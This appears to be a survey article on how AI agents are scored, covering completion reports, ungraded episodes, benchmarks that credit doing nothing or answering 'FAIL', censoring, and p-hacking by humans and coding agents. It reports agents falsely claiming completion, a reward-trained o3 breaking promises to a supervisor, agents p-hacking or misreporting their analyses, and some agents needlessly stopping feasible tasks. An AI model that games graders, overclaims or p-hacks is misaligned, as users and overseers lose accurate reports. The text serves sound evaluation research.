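Some benchmarks require the agent to announce that it has finished and give no credit if it does not. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separated this requirement from the work itself. Their benchmark, VIGIL, places an agent in a simulated house, where it sees only first-person images and receives no signal that an action has worked. The agent must end the episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed". Each of the 1,000 episodes receives two scores:

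- $W$ is 1 if the final state of the house meets the goal.
- $B$ is 1 if $W$ is 1 and the agent also files a report that matches that state.

Two models with almost the same $W$ had very different values of $B$. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal state in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their benchmark success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%, a difference of 19.7 points. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal 399 times and received credit for 174. In 201 of the other 225 cases, it ran out of steps without filing a report, usually because it kept moving around the house after the goal was met.

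If the goal is to measure the share of tasks done, $B$ understates it by 22.5 points for this model because the agent does not stop. If the agent must also tell the user that the task is done, $B$ is the right score and $W$ is too high.

In one of VIGIL's eight task types, the agent has to report whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. The report is itself the task, so $W$ means little more than that the object was in view. The gap in $B$ between the two models remains when those 125 episodes are excluded. Both models still reached the goal in about 33% of the remaining episodes, and their values of $B$ were 31% and 12%.

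The format of the report can also lower a score. On the same on-or-off questions, RoboBrain2.5-4B had the object in view 94.4% of the time but scored zero because it answered only "success" or "fail". The choice between $W$ and $B$ can reverse a ranking. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B reached the goal more often than the version that reasons before acting (39.2% against 30.7%), but its benchmark success was lower (18.9% against 26.4%).

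An agent can file many false reports even when the difference between $W$ and $B$ is small. For Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was only 4.1 points, but the model filed a false report in 69.9% of its episodes. The difference was small because the model rarely reached the goal and so had few successes to leave unreported. Taking its reports at face value would have given a success rate of roughly 90%, when $W$ was 25.2%. On the same benchmark, $B$ can therefore understate one agent's success, and relying on reports would greatly overstate another's.

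### Why agents' reports go wrong

A false claim may simply reflect a poor estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each finished patch was correct. It could inspect the code but not run it.

| Model | Average estimate | True success | AUROC |
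|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values are a bigger obstacle than the high averages. When correct and incorrect patches receive similar estimates, a stricter threshold lowers $a$ almost as much as it lowers $b$. If the estimates were all simply too high by the same amount, an evaluator could subtract the excess or accept only work with a very high estimate.

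Seeing more of the work did not reliably make the estimates more accurate. Estimates made before any code existed separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although the differences were within the margin of error. The average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The drop averaged 46 points in runs that went on to succeed and 38 points in those that failed, so a falling estimate was not a sign of failure.

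Asking the reviewer to look for bugs rather than check correctness reduced the overestimate by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so the prompt made the model more cautious without making it better at recognising errors. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad patches, but Kaddour and colleagues had too few tasks to rule out chance.

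Missing or misleading feedback is another cause. In one of the altered browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item and received a forged message that the request had succeeded. It declared the task complete without checking the order's status. It should have checked, but the message was some evidence that the task was complete.

VIGIL tested the effect of telling agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 each gained about 13 points in $B$, nearly all of it because they reached the goal more often. This feedback did little for the models with the worst reporting. The share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 filed a false report fell by 23 percentage points, but the model more often filed no report at all, and its $B$ rose by only 0.9 points. InternVL3.5-38B ran into far fewer blocked paths but was just as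 likely as before to file no report. Chen and colleagues did not tell agents when they had met the goal, so their experiment does not show whether doing so would have fixed the reports.

A lack of feedback cannot easily explain the false claims of completion in OverclaimBench, because the agent's context contained a record of which files it had opened. Training is a plausible cause. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. If the grader reads a confident summary and cannot see that half the files were skipped, admitting the omission may score lower than falsely claiming to have finished. A model could also learn to claim completion even if the grader makes no such mistake. If its training tasks were so easy that it always finished them, finishing a task and saying it was finished would have earned the same reward. The model need not intend to deceive anyone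 in either case.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that training can make a model more responsive to what it expects a grader to reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

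The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's description therefore grew during training, from 16 percentage points to 78. The experiment covers one training run and short programming tasks, and it measured broken promises, not false claims of completion. Smyth and colleagues also infer that the result applies to success rates, but they did not test this.

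If training is the cause, correcting it has proved difficult. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false statements about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

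## Episodes that go ungraded or earn credit by default

How an episode ends can determine whether the official grader runs. In VIGIL, agents lose credit for finished work when their reports are missing. A crash or an unexpected goodbye can also lose them credit by preventing the grader from starting. In other cases, agents earn credit without any check because they left everything unchanged or declared the task impossible.

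### Four endings on 200 tasks

Suppose an agent works on 200 tasks and its episodes end in four ways.

| Ending | Episodes | Passed the official grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed completion | 150 | 110 |
| Budget ran out | 20 | 5 |
| Agent gave up | 20 | 0 |
| Crashed before grading | 10 | Unknown |

An episode that reaches its budget limit can still pass, because the work may already be correct by then. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, a 7-billion-parameter agent reached its 100-step limit in 147 runs, and 15 of those passed.

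The agent succeeded on 110 of the 150 tasks it claimed to have completed, or 73%. Over all 200 tasks, with the ten crashes counted as failures, it succeeded on 115, or 57.5%. Leaving out the crashes gives 115/190, or 60.5%, which is right only if the agent would have passed the crashed tasks as often as the others. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 57.5%, if the agent would have failed all ten, to 62.5%, if it would have passed them all.

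The graded fraction is the share of episodes on which the official grader actually ran, here 95%. If the graded fraction is $g$ and a share $s$ of the graded episodes passed, the success rate over all episodes lies between

$$gs \quad\text{and}\quad gs + (1-g).$$

The bounds differ by the share of episodes left ungraded, and adding more tasks does not shrink that gap. If the evaluators had graded only the episodes the agent claimed to have completed, they would have graded 75% of episodes, and the bounds would be 55% and 80%.

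The 73% is useful for judging how far to trust this agent's claims of completion, but it is a poor way to compare agents because an agent can raise it by attempting fewer tasks. A second agent that claims completion on 60 of the 200 tasks, passes 54 of those 60 and solves nothing else would score 90% on this measure and 27% over all tasks.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, found a smaller effect of this kind in two public SWE-bench Verified submissions that used the same GPT-4o model with different scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent produced no patch on 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none on four. When missing patches were counted as failures, Agentless led by 15.6 points. Scoring only the submitted patches cut the lead to 13.3 points, because it excluded far more of SWE-agent's failures.

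How ungraded episodes are counted hardly matters when there are few of them. *StopLoss* (2026), a study of stopping failing agents early, calculated one model's success rate over 266 SWE-bench Pro tasks, although only 261 of the model's runs had a verdict. The model solved 132 tasks, or 49.6%. If all five ungraded runs had succeeded, the rate would have been 51.5%.

Readers can rarely make this calculation. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Most of the scoring procedures they examined dropped failures without showing how many.

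### Keeping every patient in the count

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a drug trial because of side effects or because the drug isn't working. Comparing only the patients who finish the course makes the drug look better than it is, because it leaves out many of those the drug harmed or didn't help. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every enrolled patient in their assigned group, whatever treatment they went on to take. It estimates the effect of prescribing the drug, including the chance that patients stop taking it.

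Dividing by all 200 tasks is the equivalent for agents, and it measures success as deployed. The 73% is like a result for only the patients who finished the course. Counting every task also keeps comparisons between agents fair, because all agents are then scored on the same set. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study of tau2-bench, Im (2026) followed this principle by using task-level criteria to fix the denominators in advance, "independent of how the episode ended".

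Intention-to-treat analysis determines which patients to count, but it can't supply the outcomes of patients who disappeared. Trial statisticians still have to make an assumption about those outcomes or report bounds. Counting an ungraded episode as a failure is also an assumption, and it was badly wrong on one prominent leaderboard.

### A leaderboard that graded half of one agent's episodes

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, ran the same models under different scaffolds on τ-bench's airline tasks. Its Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to the benchmark, while its Generalist scaffold was meant for tasks of any kind. According to the leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 56% with the Tool-Calling scaffold and 18% with the Generalist. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do much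 worse on specialised work.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced most of the apparent gap between the Generalist and Tool-Calling scaffolds to the grader. The audit compared nine models that HAL had run under both scaffolds, on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's published success rate on these tasks was 0.30, 13 points behind Tool-Calling's.

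τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends, either with the simulated customer's stop message or when the agent uses a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human employee. The Generalist did its work, sent the customer one closing message and exited. If it had transferred the customer along the way, the grader ran. Otherwise the customer usually did not answer with the stop message, the grader never compared the databases, and HAL stored the episode with a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's.

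Liu graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's recorded actions and applying the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. The Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which left the two tied. Leaving the episodes ungraded had therefore lowered the score of an agent that ended its conversations in a way the benchmark did not account for.

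Excluding the ungraded episodes would also have distorted the score. If the 51% holds for these 41 tasks, the Generalist passed about 59% of its graded episodes and about 27% of the ungraded ones. Exclusion would therefore have made the score about 16 points too high, while counting the ungraded episodes as failures made it 13 points too low.

Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up. The benchmark passes such a task if the database is unchanged, so an agent can pass without helping the customer. On tasks that required a change, the Generalist's success rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Those extra passes are credible because the agent had made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed episodes. The regraded 0.43 is fair for comparing the scaffolds, because Tool-Calling had already received the same credit on lookup tasks, but it is weaker evidence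 of what either scaffold can do.

The replay has its own errors, which probably make the corrected score slightly too low. When Liu tested it on Generalist episodes that already had a grade, it reproduced the grade in 84% of cases, and nearly all the mismatches were passes that the replay marked as failures. The results for individual models are also rough, because each is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes. The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models after the correction, mostly by a few points.

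Liu reported the problem on 3 September 2026. By early October, HAL's maintainers had reproduced it and labelled the Generalist scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. A month later, the scores had still not changed.

### Credit for leaving everything alone

τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then identical to the one at the start. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested what this rule gives away while developing their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who build or use benchmarks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its airline score beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

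*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty episode satisfied five of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%. The problem is far larger in the airline tasks.

Let $u$ be the share of tasks on which the database should stay as it is, $r$ the chance that the agent leaves it alone on those tasks, and $s$ its success rate on the rest. Its score is

$$ur + (1-u)s.$$

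With $u = 0.38$, a score of 35% is compatible with any value of $s$ from zero to 56%. The formula also shows that an agent may lose little by giving up. Suppose an agent correctly leaves the database alone on 70% of tasks that need no change and succeeds on 30% of tasks that need one, for a score of 45%. If it abandons half of all its episodes at random before changing anything, $s$ falls to 15%. But $r$ rises to 85% because the agent makes fewer forbidden changes, so the score falls only to 42%.

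These tasks can catch forbidden changes, which agents without added safeguards made in 19.3% of airline episodes in Im's experiments. But a check of the final database can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and refused from one that did nothing. Im's own rule-based check can't either, because when a task calls for no change, it labels any episode without one a "correct refusal". It does report refusals separately from completed changes, so a reader could see that an idle agent's passes all came from refusals.

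According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of tau2-bench has since added a second test to most retail tasks, in which a language model judges whether written requirements were met, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any such requirements. Grading for the airline tasks still uses the database and required phrases in the agent's replies, so an idle agent can presumably still pass airline tasks that require neither a database change nor a particular answer.

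HAL now bases its main results on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a selection of 26 of the original 50 tasks. It excludes tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or requests that are impossible because they involve past dates. The selection can still include sound tasks where the agent should refuse the request, and the database check would pass an agent that ignored such a task.

### "Impossible" as an accepted answer

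One remedy is to give credit on an impossible task only if the agent declares it impossible. But if the grader requires no evidence for the declaration, an agent can pass without checking whether it is true.

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, gives full credit on its impossible tasks if the agent's last action is "FAIL". *AnyAct* (2026) uses 198 OSWorld tasks, 21 of which are impossible. An agent that ended every task with "FAIL" would score 11% on the whole set and 38% on the tasks for the image editor GIMP, where ten of 26 are impossible.

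A good agent can earn the same credit honestly by checking whether a task is feasible before starting work, as the stronger agent in *CURA* did. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones, and the 20 refusals together cost less than one average task. It falsely claimed to have completed the other seven impossible tasks. *CURA* reports refusals of feasible tasks alongside correct refusals, which distinguishes such an agent from one that always answers "FAIL".

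WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, expects the answer "N/A" when a task can't be done. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model judging those answers also accepted an empty reply. *WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow's revision covering all 812 tasks, replaces "N/A" with codes for specific reasons, such as a missing item or a lack of permission, so an agent must identify why the task failed. It also requires the agent to state what kind of operation it performed, and it replaces the loose text matching that had let wrong answers through. *LoWAgent* (2026), a web benchmark for less widely supported languages, still asks for "N/A".

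The label "impossible" can be wrong. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, found tasks whose wording left their feasibility unclear. For example, some instructions did not say whether an image had to be downloaded from within GIMP, which is impossible, or could be downloaded another way. To make tasks impossible, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed a tool that the solution seemed to need, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still passed 460 of the altered tasks. The agent may have found another route, or the grader may have been too lenient. An evaluator who gave credit only for answering "impossible" on those tasks would have penalised any agent that found a real solution.

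*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring designed to avoid most of these problems. Agents handle requests involving NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership, and must end each episode by declaring completion, declaring the task infeasible or asking the user a question. An episode without one of these endings fails. The headline score groups tasks by the ending they call for and weights the three groups equally, so an agent that always chooses the same ending scores at most a third. If every task counted equally instead, an agent that declared everything infeasible would score 42%, passing 90 of the 213 test tasks.

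The benchmark also measures how often agents stop or ask a question when they could have completed the task. On feasible tasks built from real contracts, GPT-6.1 Sol did so 7% of the time and Mistral Small 4 60% of the time. Many pairs of tasks share an instruction but differ in one fact about the current state, such as whether an account is locked. An agent that ignores the state will usually get at least one of the pair wrong.

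### Running out of budget and giving up

An agent's decision to give up often depends on how the work is going, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on Mind2Act World, whereas a fixed budget ends an episode regardless. This difference matters when an evaluator estimates what an agent would have achieved if it had continued.

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the outcome is known. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, set out two assumptions for handling censored episodes when scoring an agent's predictions of its own success:

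- For a given task, the time of the outside stop is independent of when the outcome would have become settled.
- Given everything that happened before the stop, the stop itself carries no further information about whether the agent would succeed.

A fixed step limit can satisfy both. A monitor that halts episodes because they look hopeless violates the first. By the same reasoning, an agent that gives up when it sees no way forward violates it too.

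Raghu and colleagues applied this to 500 runs on WebShop, the simulated online shop. The agent completed 163 runs, reached the step limit in 145, and ended 192 with output that the software could not parse. They excluded those 192 because the agent's own errors had ended them, and agents that produce broken output may also be less likely to succeed. The score is valid at most for the remaining 308 runs, because the excluded runs may have been harder.

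Runs stopped by the budget can also differ from completed runs. The WebShop runs that hit the limit lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of about ten for completed runs, probably because their tasks were harder. The assumptions allow this difference, since they require only that the limit add no information beyond the task and the steps already taken.

Whether an outcome is missing depends on what the evaluation measures. An agent that runs out of steps after 30 without buying anything has failed if the measure is success within 30 steps, but its result is unknown if the measure is success with unlimited steps. Raghu and colleagues' simpler scoring method counts every episode stopped by the budget as a failure. They show that this method rewards an agent for predicting its chance of success within the budget, which can differ from its chance of eventual success.

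Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes use of censored observations without pretending to know how they would have ended. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the chance that an event has not happened by step $t$:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of episodes still under observation just before step $j$ and $d_j$ is the number in which the event happens at that step. A censored episode counts in $n_j$ until it stops.

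*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used this method on 84,540 runs modelled on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one. Runs in which the agent never took the small reward were censored at step 20, a limit the researchers had set in advance.

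About one agent in six claimed early. Roughly 6% claimed at the start, and the overall figures imply an average chance of about 0.7% of claiming at each later step. A single rate for the whole experiment would not show this pattern. The reasons agents gave also changed, from mostly impulse in the first claims to weighing pros and cons in later ones, though these explanations may not reflect what caused the choice.

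The same method can inflate a success rate if an evaluator treats giving up as ordinary censoring. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and 40 steps for each. It solves 40 tasks within 20 steps, gives up on 30 at step 20, and solves 15 of the remaining 30 before the limit. Its success as deployed is 55%. With the abandoned tasks censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of success by step 40 is

$$1 - \left(1-\frac{40}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{15}{30}\right) = 70\%.$$

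The extra 15 points come from assuming that the agent would have solved half of the tasks it abandoned, as it did with the tasks it continued. If it abandoned them because it could not have solved them, its ability at the set budget is also 55% and the estimate is 15 points too high.

Raghu and colleagues point to methods for informative censoring that could reduce this error, such as giving more weight to continued episodes that resembled the abandoned ones. The reweighted estimate can still be wrong if the log doesn't include whatever led the agent to give up.

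## What research on p-hacking shows, in people and in AI agents

Scientists have some of the control that agents have over an evaluation. They decide when to stop collecting data, what to try again and which result to report. Statisticians have spent decades measuring how these decisions distort published findings. In 2026, several teams repeated parts of that work with AI agents as the scientists.

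Most of this research is about significance tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect, and gives a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called significant. When there is no effect, a single test planned in advance still gives a significant result 5% of the time, and this is called a false positive.

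P-hacking means trying different ways of collecting or analysing data until one gives a significant result, then reporting only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. The lab's findings about plate sizes and children's eating habits shaped public policy before investigators showed that it had often reanalysed its data until effects appeared. Eighteen of its papers were retracted.

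### Looking again until p falls below 0.05

*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculated how often a researcher would get a false positive by testing a worthless treatment after every batch of patients and stopping as soon as p fell below 0.05. The last column shows the rate if the researcher instead discarded the old data and tested a fresh sample each time.

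| Number of looks | False positives, accumulating data | False positives, fresh sample each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |

Each time a researcher tests the data, there is another chance of crossing the significance threshold, and a crossing counts even if the next batch of data would have reversed it. The error rate grows more slowly than it would if each test used independent data, because each test reuses all the earlier observations and so tends to repeat the previous test's errors. It still approaches 100% as the number of tests grows, so a researcher with unlimited patients would eventually find a significant effect of a treatment that does nothing.

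A stricter significance threshold can bring the false-positive rate back down. With five equally spaced looks at the data, a threshold of about 1.6% at each look gives an overall rate of 5%. The researcher has to plan the looks in advance, but anytime-valid tests remove this restriction.

### Ordinary choices in psychology

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how common research habits change the false-positive rate. In one simulation, the researcher collected data from 20 people per group and, if the result was not significant, added ten more per group and tested again. The second test raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. A researcher who started with ten people per group and tested after each addition, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time.

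Optional stopping did more damage in combination with other choices.

| What the researcher could do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Add ten people per group after a failed test | 7.7% |
| Choose between two related outcome measures, or average them | 9.5% |
| Both of the above | 14.4% |
| Also adjust for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 30.9% |
| Also drop one of three experimental conditions | 60.7% |

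To show that p-hacking could produce a false result with real participants, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). They had checked the data after roughly every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop, and had left several measures and a condition out of the first write-up.

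For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. Among those told that honest answers would increase a donation to charity, 58% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data, and 22.5% admitted to stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for. The survey asked whether respondents had ever done these things, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many studies were affected. Most of those who admitted to a practice thought it was defensible, which suggests that they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

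### Medical trials that stop early

In many medical trials, researchers analyze the data partway through so that doctors can stop giving patients the worse treatment. Strict thresholds for these interim analyses control false positives, but trials that stop early still tend to overstate the size of a real benefit.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same questions but had not. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 29% lower in the stopped trials. If the relative risk were 0.80 in the completed trials, it would typically be about 0.57 in the stopped ones, so a 20% reduction in risk would appear as a 43% reduction. The difference was largest in trials with few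 events, and it persisted even in trials with a formal stopping rule.

Some statisticians object that such trials need not mislead anyone who pools all the evidence. Suppose a treatment cures an extra 10 patients in every 100. Many identical trials test it, and each stops halfway if its estimate exceeds 20 extra cures per 100. If the halfway estimates are normally distributed around the true effect with a standard error of 10, the trials divide as follows.

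| Trials | Share of trials | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 16% | 25 extra cures |
| Ran to full size | 84% | 8.6 extra cures |
| All, weighted by number of patients | 100% | 10 extra cures |

The pooled estimate is right because the trials stopped early are smaller and so get less weight, and because the completed trials underestimate the benefit, which offsets the overestimate from the stopped ones. Excluding the stopped trials would therefore understate the benefit. Comparing the two groups also exaggerates the bias of the stopped trials, at least where the completed trials could have stopped early too. Schou and Marschner (2013) reached similar conclusions in *Meta-Analysis of Clinical Trials with Early Stopping* and recommended including both kinds of trial in the pool.

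This defence works only if there are completed trials to consider alongside the stopped one. If the first trial stops early with a very strong result, others may never start, because withholding the treatment can seem unethical. A doctor who reads only the stopped trial would then expect 25 extra cures instead of 10.

### Agents as analysts

With agents, each additional analysis takes very little extra effort, and researchers have begun to rely on them. According to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had adopted coding agents in their work.

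Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions to test whether the two agents would search for significant results on request. The agents generally refused when asked directly, but they carried out the same search when the team described it as a responsible way to report uncertainty.

Employees at Meta have found similar wordings on their own. The company has an agent that helps them interpret A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly divided groups of users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that some experimenters asked it to look for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for valid reasons to exclude an inconvenient date. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing unfavourable days.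 Without a count, we can't tell how common this was. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches and for proposals to extend an experiment after seeing its results.

An agent may also p-hack when nobody asks it to. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

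The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. Testing each of the 18 measurements once would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent, and less often if they were correlated. GPT-6-Luna could exceed that rate because it was also free to choose subgroups and control variables. On data from three real economics studies, altered so that the treatment could have no effect, it reported a significant result 97% of the time, including every time for one of the studies.

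The same agents can be much more restrained in other settings, so an agent's good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another. Gunsilius and colleagues asked several of them for the "most statistically compelling finding" in the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food employment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 results, and the team found no sign that significance influenced its choice. It sometimes recognised the dataset, but disguising the data made almost no difference.

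### Beliefs, instructions and verdicts

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs could influence its analysis even when it wasn't told to find a particular result. The title refers to the many reasonable choices that can lead an analyst to different conclusions. Some agents read a short paragraph expressing a pro-immigration view, and others read one expressing an anti-immigration view. All used the same survey data to estimate how immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

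The gap between the two groups' conclusions was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the team shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, but they diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap further. A reader would have had trouble noticing this, because 86% of the reports across four research questions passed an AI review for major errors. Most human reviewers also accepted 31 of the 40 reports they checked.

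The effect of assigned political beliefs seems to have faded in newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Yet when asked for something compelling, GPT-6-Luna still found significant effects in 98% of the datasets that had none.

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question. Telling Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs declaring it supported from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of its estimates barely changed. The agent did this mostly by leaving out the rule it should have used to decide whether the estimates supported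 the hypothesis. This resembles a false claim of completion, where the final report is wrong about work that anyone could check.

### Correcting an agent's p-value by replaying it

Gunsilius and colleagues correct an AI agent's p-values by rerunning the agent to see what it would have done with different data. A human researcher's choices under different data are hard to reconstruct.

Let $u$ be the p-value the agent reported. Let $a_1$ be the chance that the agent chooses the same analysis on datasets where that analysis gives a p-value of $u$ or lower, and $a_0$ the chance that it does so on all other datasets. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so Bayes' rule gives the corrected value:

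$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the p-value does not influence the agent's choice, $a_1 = a_0$ and the correction changes nothing. If the agent chooses the analysis only when it looks good, $a_0 = 0$ and the corrected value is 1, so the result is not evidence.

To estimate the two chances, the team draws many smaller samples from the original data and runs the agent's finished code on each. This step takes little compute and separates the favourable samples from the unfavourable ones. The team then restarts the agent from the original prompt on samples of both kinds and counts how often it reaches the same analysis.

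On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable replays and 7.2% of the others, so

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.025 \times 0.126}{0.025 \times 0.126 + 0.975 \times 0.072} \approx 0.043.$$

The corrected p-value is still below 0.05. But its upper bound, which accounts for the limited number of replays, is 0.052, so the result is no longer significant under the team's more cautious test.

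In the simulations without any effect, the replay test reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On the altered real data, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. But when the team added a real effect, the replay test detected it only half the time, while a test planned in advance would detect it 79% of the time. The replay test can also require many runs, and the minimum-wage result alone took about 3,000 replays. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, which left nothing to estimate.

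The method assumes that the agent selects in a similar way on small samples and on the full data, and that it describes its own analysis accurately. The second is a strong assumption because agents often misreport their work, although Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check the descriptions in the minimum-wage study. They also warn against adding replays until the corrected result becomes significant, since that would be optional stopping again.

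Agents sometimes try to correct for the number of analyses they tried, but their corrections are erratic. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses of the minimum-wage data and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053. When it ran on smaller samples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses. A standard correction for multiple tests needs a list of analyses fixed before anyone sees the data, including those the agent would have tried if the early results had been different. In the simulations, agents never returned the corrected p-value for their headline finding.

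Thomas and colleagues address a related problem, which arises when researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument. A researcher who uses a model to classify texts can keep rewording the prompt until the classifications support the desired conclusion. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, offers little protection because the researcher can try out prompts and settings on the model first. They propose registering the prompt and settings, then running the study on the first suitable model released afterwards.

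The test used two tasks with known answers. One was to detect AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which should have contained none. In that task, 73.9% of the settings that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next model, compared with 72.7% in the other task. In a preregistered follow-up, six of seven such settings did not produce a false finding again. The remaining settings still produced false findings on the new model, so switching models is not a fully independent check.

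### How far the comparison with benchmarks goes

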